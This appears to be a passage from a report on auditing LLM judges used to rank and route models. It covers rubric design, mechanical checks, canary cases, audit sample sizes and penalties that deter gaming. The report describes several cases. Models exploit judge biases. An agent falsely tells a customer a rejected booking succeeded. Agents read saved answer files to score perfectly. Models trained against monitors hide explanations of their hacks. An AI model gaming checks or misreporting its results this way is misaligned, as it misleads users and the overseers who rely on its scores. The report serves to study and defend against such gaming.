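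The experiments trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. Dropout, which removed half the judging criteria, helped the 8-billion-parameter model most on science questions, where the average reference score late in training was 57.4 with dropout and 50.4 without it. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1 and 28.2. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Each setup was run only once.

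Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all ask for clear structure and each is removed independently with 50% probability, all three are removed only one time in eight. The rest of the time, a well-structured template still earns a reward. Removing similar criteria together improved the reference score further at every model size.

Yang and colleagues applied dropout inside their own training, and nobody has tested a version for an outside operator. An operator could score each answer on a random part of its rubric, but the average rewards for different habits would stay in roughly the same proportions. A developer with a copy of the judge could also train against the full rubric.

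### Deriving the rubric from outcomes

In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) derived rubrics from cases with known outcomes, whereas operators usually write them from their own ideas about good answers. The judge in the study read records of AI agents handling customer service tasks and decided whether each agent had succeeded. The test environment determined the true outcome by checking whether the customer database ended in the right state.

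Their method, RubricForge, has a language model read the cases the judge got wrong, along with the true outcomes, and rewrite the rubric. The researchers keep the version that agrees best with a separate set of cases. The final rubric's criteria included whether the agent had verified the order and whether its tools had returned errors. In one test case, the booking system rejected a payment, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The judge passed this agent under a generic rubric and failed it under the new one.

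Among 52 failed tasks, the new rubric reduced false passes from nine to six, a drop of one third, although the paper's summary describes it as roughly half. The rubrics gave different results on only these three cases, and the difference could easily be luck, since three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time. Under either rubric, the judge also failed eight of the ten agents that had succeeded. On a second benchmark, about online shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47. The judge had just 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might make better use of the new rubric.

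Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had even less success with rewriting. Four rounds of changes to a code-quality rubric never raised the judge's exact agreement with reference scores above its starting value of 46.3%, and agreement fell as low as 42.6%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score, with no change to the criteria, then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five repositories out of 54.

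The same study shows how a small test set can make a judge look better than it is. Wahi tuned the judge on 15 repositories and reached 80% agreement there (12 of 15), compared with 51.9% on all 54 (28 of 54). Agreement on the other 39 was therefore only about 41%. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because human experts scored only the first 15 repositories, while a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest and may have made mistakes.

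### Checks that overrule the judge

Wahi mainly proposes letting fixed rules overrule the judge. The proposal comes from several months of running systems that automatically rewrite prompts to raise a judge's score, mostly for reviewing contracts. In one early run, the system replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, and the software recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because human scores averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the system selected the broken prompt as the best.

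Under the new arrangement, a change needs the judge's approval and must also pass mechanical checks, and the judge can't override a failed check. In about 50 rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

Wahi also uses canary cases, which are questions whose stored answer no honest analysis could produce. A model that gives the stored answer has probably seen the answer key. The idea came from an accident in which agents got a perfect score on 47 contract cases, including a faulty one, because they had been reading saved results. Without access to those files, they scored 68.1%. An operator of a shared judge could plant canary cases among its test questions. For ordinary answers, it could use a program to check whether code runs, a sum is right or a cited page exists.

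Fixed rules make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based math checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting or notation. On general science questions, rule-based checkers reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. If every rejection is final, honest developers lose traffic whenever their models write a correct answer in an unexpected form. Developers would then train their models to suit the checker. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rejected English answers, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

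Tests for code tend to err in the other direction, by accepting bad programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) used a language model to look for cheating solutions to 49 software tasks. On eight of the tasks, the tests passed a solution that a human reader judged to be a hack. An operator can tighten such tests, but a stricter test may also reject correct solutions, so the paper recommends running every repaired test on a solution known to be correct.

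### Telling a real fix from a memorized one

Suppose an audit finds that a model gives confident wrong answers to 20% of 200 prompts and that the judge accepts them. The developer has a record of those prompts and can train on the correct answers. If a second audit with the same prompts finds only 2%, the model may have become less prone to confident wrong answers in general, or it may have only learned the answers to those 200 prompts.

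In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem as a game between an auditor and a trainer. They study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, but they extend the framework to any audit in which the auditor can only query the model. In each round, the auditor sends prompts, and the trainer trains the model on them and on variations of them. They treat prompts as points in a space and assume that training on one prompt corrects the model's behavior on every prompt within a distance ε of it. The auditor keeps finding failures as long as its prompts fall outside these corrected areas.

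The proofs cover a simple version in which the prompts lie on a circle of circumference 1. The auditor has p evenly spaced prompts and sends one per round, in order. The trainer can shift the prompts it has seen by multiples of 1/q. The critical distance is

ε* = gcd(p, q) / (pq),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. With p = 5 and q = 3, this is 1/15. Below that distance, the trainer's shifted prompts are too far from the auditor's to help, so the auditor finds a failure in each of the first five rounds. Slightly above it, a shift of 1/3 lands close enough to the prompt at 2/5, and the trainer can cover all five prompts in three rounds.

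The result also depends on whether the trainer's shifts line up with the auditor's prompts. If ε is tiny and the trainer has ten possible shifts, an auditor with 100 prompts finds failures for only ten rounds, because the shifts land exactly on its later prompts. With 101 prompts, it finds failures for 101 rounds. This suggests that auditors should vary their prompts in ways that developers are unlikely to reproduce, although the example assumes that prompts lie on a circle, which real prompts don't.

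Wang and colleagues then tested the assumption that a fix works mainly on prompts similar to those it was trained on. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, then tested them on 2,999 others. All three refused more often when a new prompt resembled one from training. This supports the assumption but doesn't test the game's predicted outcomes, because the researchers didn't have an auditor and a trainer play it over several rounds.

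An operator therefore needs new prompts for every audit. If it routes live traffic, it can randomly sample real queries after the models have answered them. Developers see every query, but they can't tell which ones the operator will check. To do well by memorizing, a model would have to handle nearly all of its users' queries correctly, which is what the operator wants.

### What an audit costs

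An expert scores each sampled answer, and the operator subtracts the expert's score from the judge's. The average difference estimates the judge's mean error for that model. The operator can then subtract this estimate from the model's average judge score, which costs little to compute over many more answers.

If single errors have a standard deviation of σ points, the number of checks needed for a 95% margin of m points is

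n = (1.96σ / m)².

For σ = 25 and m = 2, this is 24.5², or about 600 checks per model. Forty models would need 24,000 checks, which would take experts 4,000 hours at ten minutes each. With 600 checks per model, the margin for the difference between two models is 2.8 points, so comparing them to within 2 points would take about 1,200 checks each. With a better judge, whose errors had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, a quarter as many checks would be enough.

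The operator has to estimate the judge's error separately for each model, because an average can hide a large error on one of them. If one of 40 models exploits a bias worth 10 points and the judge scores the others without bias, the average error is only 0.25 points. Judge errors also differ between jailbreak methods. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected the methods' published success rates by estimating how often the judge was right when it reported a success. The rates fell considerably for several methods, so an uncorrected comparison would have favored those with more false successes.

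The sample also has to be random, because checking only the answers on which a panel of judges disagrees would miss the errors the judges share. To save money, the operator could check 100 answers per model first, for a margin of 4.9 points, and do the other 500 checks only for models with suspiciously high estimates. If five of 40 models needed the second stage, the total would fall from 24,000 checks to 6,500, but the operator would often miss small biases.

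An audit of a judge loses value as the models it grades change. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An operator who used the 68% rate to correct the stronger model's scores would badly overrate that model.

Occasional checks may also have little effect on what a model learns. Gupta and Joshi describe training runs by Egashira and colleagues in which a correct checker replaced a flawed one at regular intervals. Using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau in accuracy into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trick that fooled the flawed checker. An operator that can check only a small share of answers therefore needs to penalize exploits heavily when it finds them.

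### When gaming stops paying

A developer that cares only about profit won't game the judge if

chance of detection × loss if detected > gain from gaming.

Suppose a trick adds 5 points to a model's judge score and brings in extra traffic worth 10 before the audit. Honest models have a mean error of zero, and the operator flags any model whose estimated error exceeds the 95% margin. With σ = 25, the number of checks has these effects:

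| Checks per model | Checks for 40 models | Model flagged above | Chance of detecting the trick | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 600 | 12.7 points | 12% | 85 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 4.9 points | 52% | 19 |
| 600 | 24,000 | 2.0 points | over 99% | 10 |

With few checks, the operator needs a heavy penalty, and some honest developers will be penalized too. Each honest model has a 2.5% chance of being flagged by bad luck, so about one would be flagged in a round of 40. With a loss of 85, an honest developer would lose about 2 per audit on average. The operator can reduce this risk by running a second audit on new answers before imposing a penalty.

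Subtracting the judge's bias from a developer's future scores is not enough to deter gaming, because the developer keeps what it gained before the audit. The penalty has to exceed those gains, for example through a period of reduced traffic. But a high judge error doesn't prove intent, since a model may have picked up the judge's preferences from another model's answers without its developer knowing.

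Developers can also make detection less likely if the detector is a model they can train against. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that more accurate detectors led to less reward hacking. Higher accuracy also led to better performance after training with idealized detectors, but performance with realistic detectors fell below that trend. When an LLM judge monitored coding answers, 29% of the hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored training. Human experts are harder to practice on because a developer can't query them thousands of times, but a well-written wrong answer can mislead them too.

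### Later outcomes as a reference

Operators could replace some expert checks with records of what happens to users afterward, such as whether a customer reopened a support request, whether code still worked a week later, or whether a user had to ask the same question again. These outcomes reflect usefulness more directly than any score, and they come from ordinary use. But they're often unavailable when the operator has to choose a model. Quinn and colleagues point out that testing an agent's action in a live system could mean actually issuing the refund or placing the order.

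Raw outcomes are also misleading when a router sends different queries to different models. Suppose Model A succeeds on 60% of hard queries and 90% of easy ones, while Model B succeeds on 50% and 85%. A is better at both. But if 80% of the queries routed to A are hard and 80% of those routed to B are easy, A's overall success rate will be 66% and B's 78%. The operator can correct this by assigning a small share of queries at random. If the random queries are half hard and half easy, A would succeed on 75% of them and B on 67.5%. Measuring that difference to within 2 points would take about 3,900 random queries per model, but no expert would have to read them.

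Random assignment doesn't remove biases in the outcome measure. If the operator counts a conversation without a follow-up question as a success, a confident wrong answer will count as a success whenever the user believes it. Users who give up and leave will look the same as satisfied ones. Developers could also train their models to discourage follow-up questions, just as they could train them to score well with a judge.

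Longer-term outcomes are harder to fake but may arrive too late. A user may learn that a tax answer was wrong only when the authorities reject the return a year later. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times.
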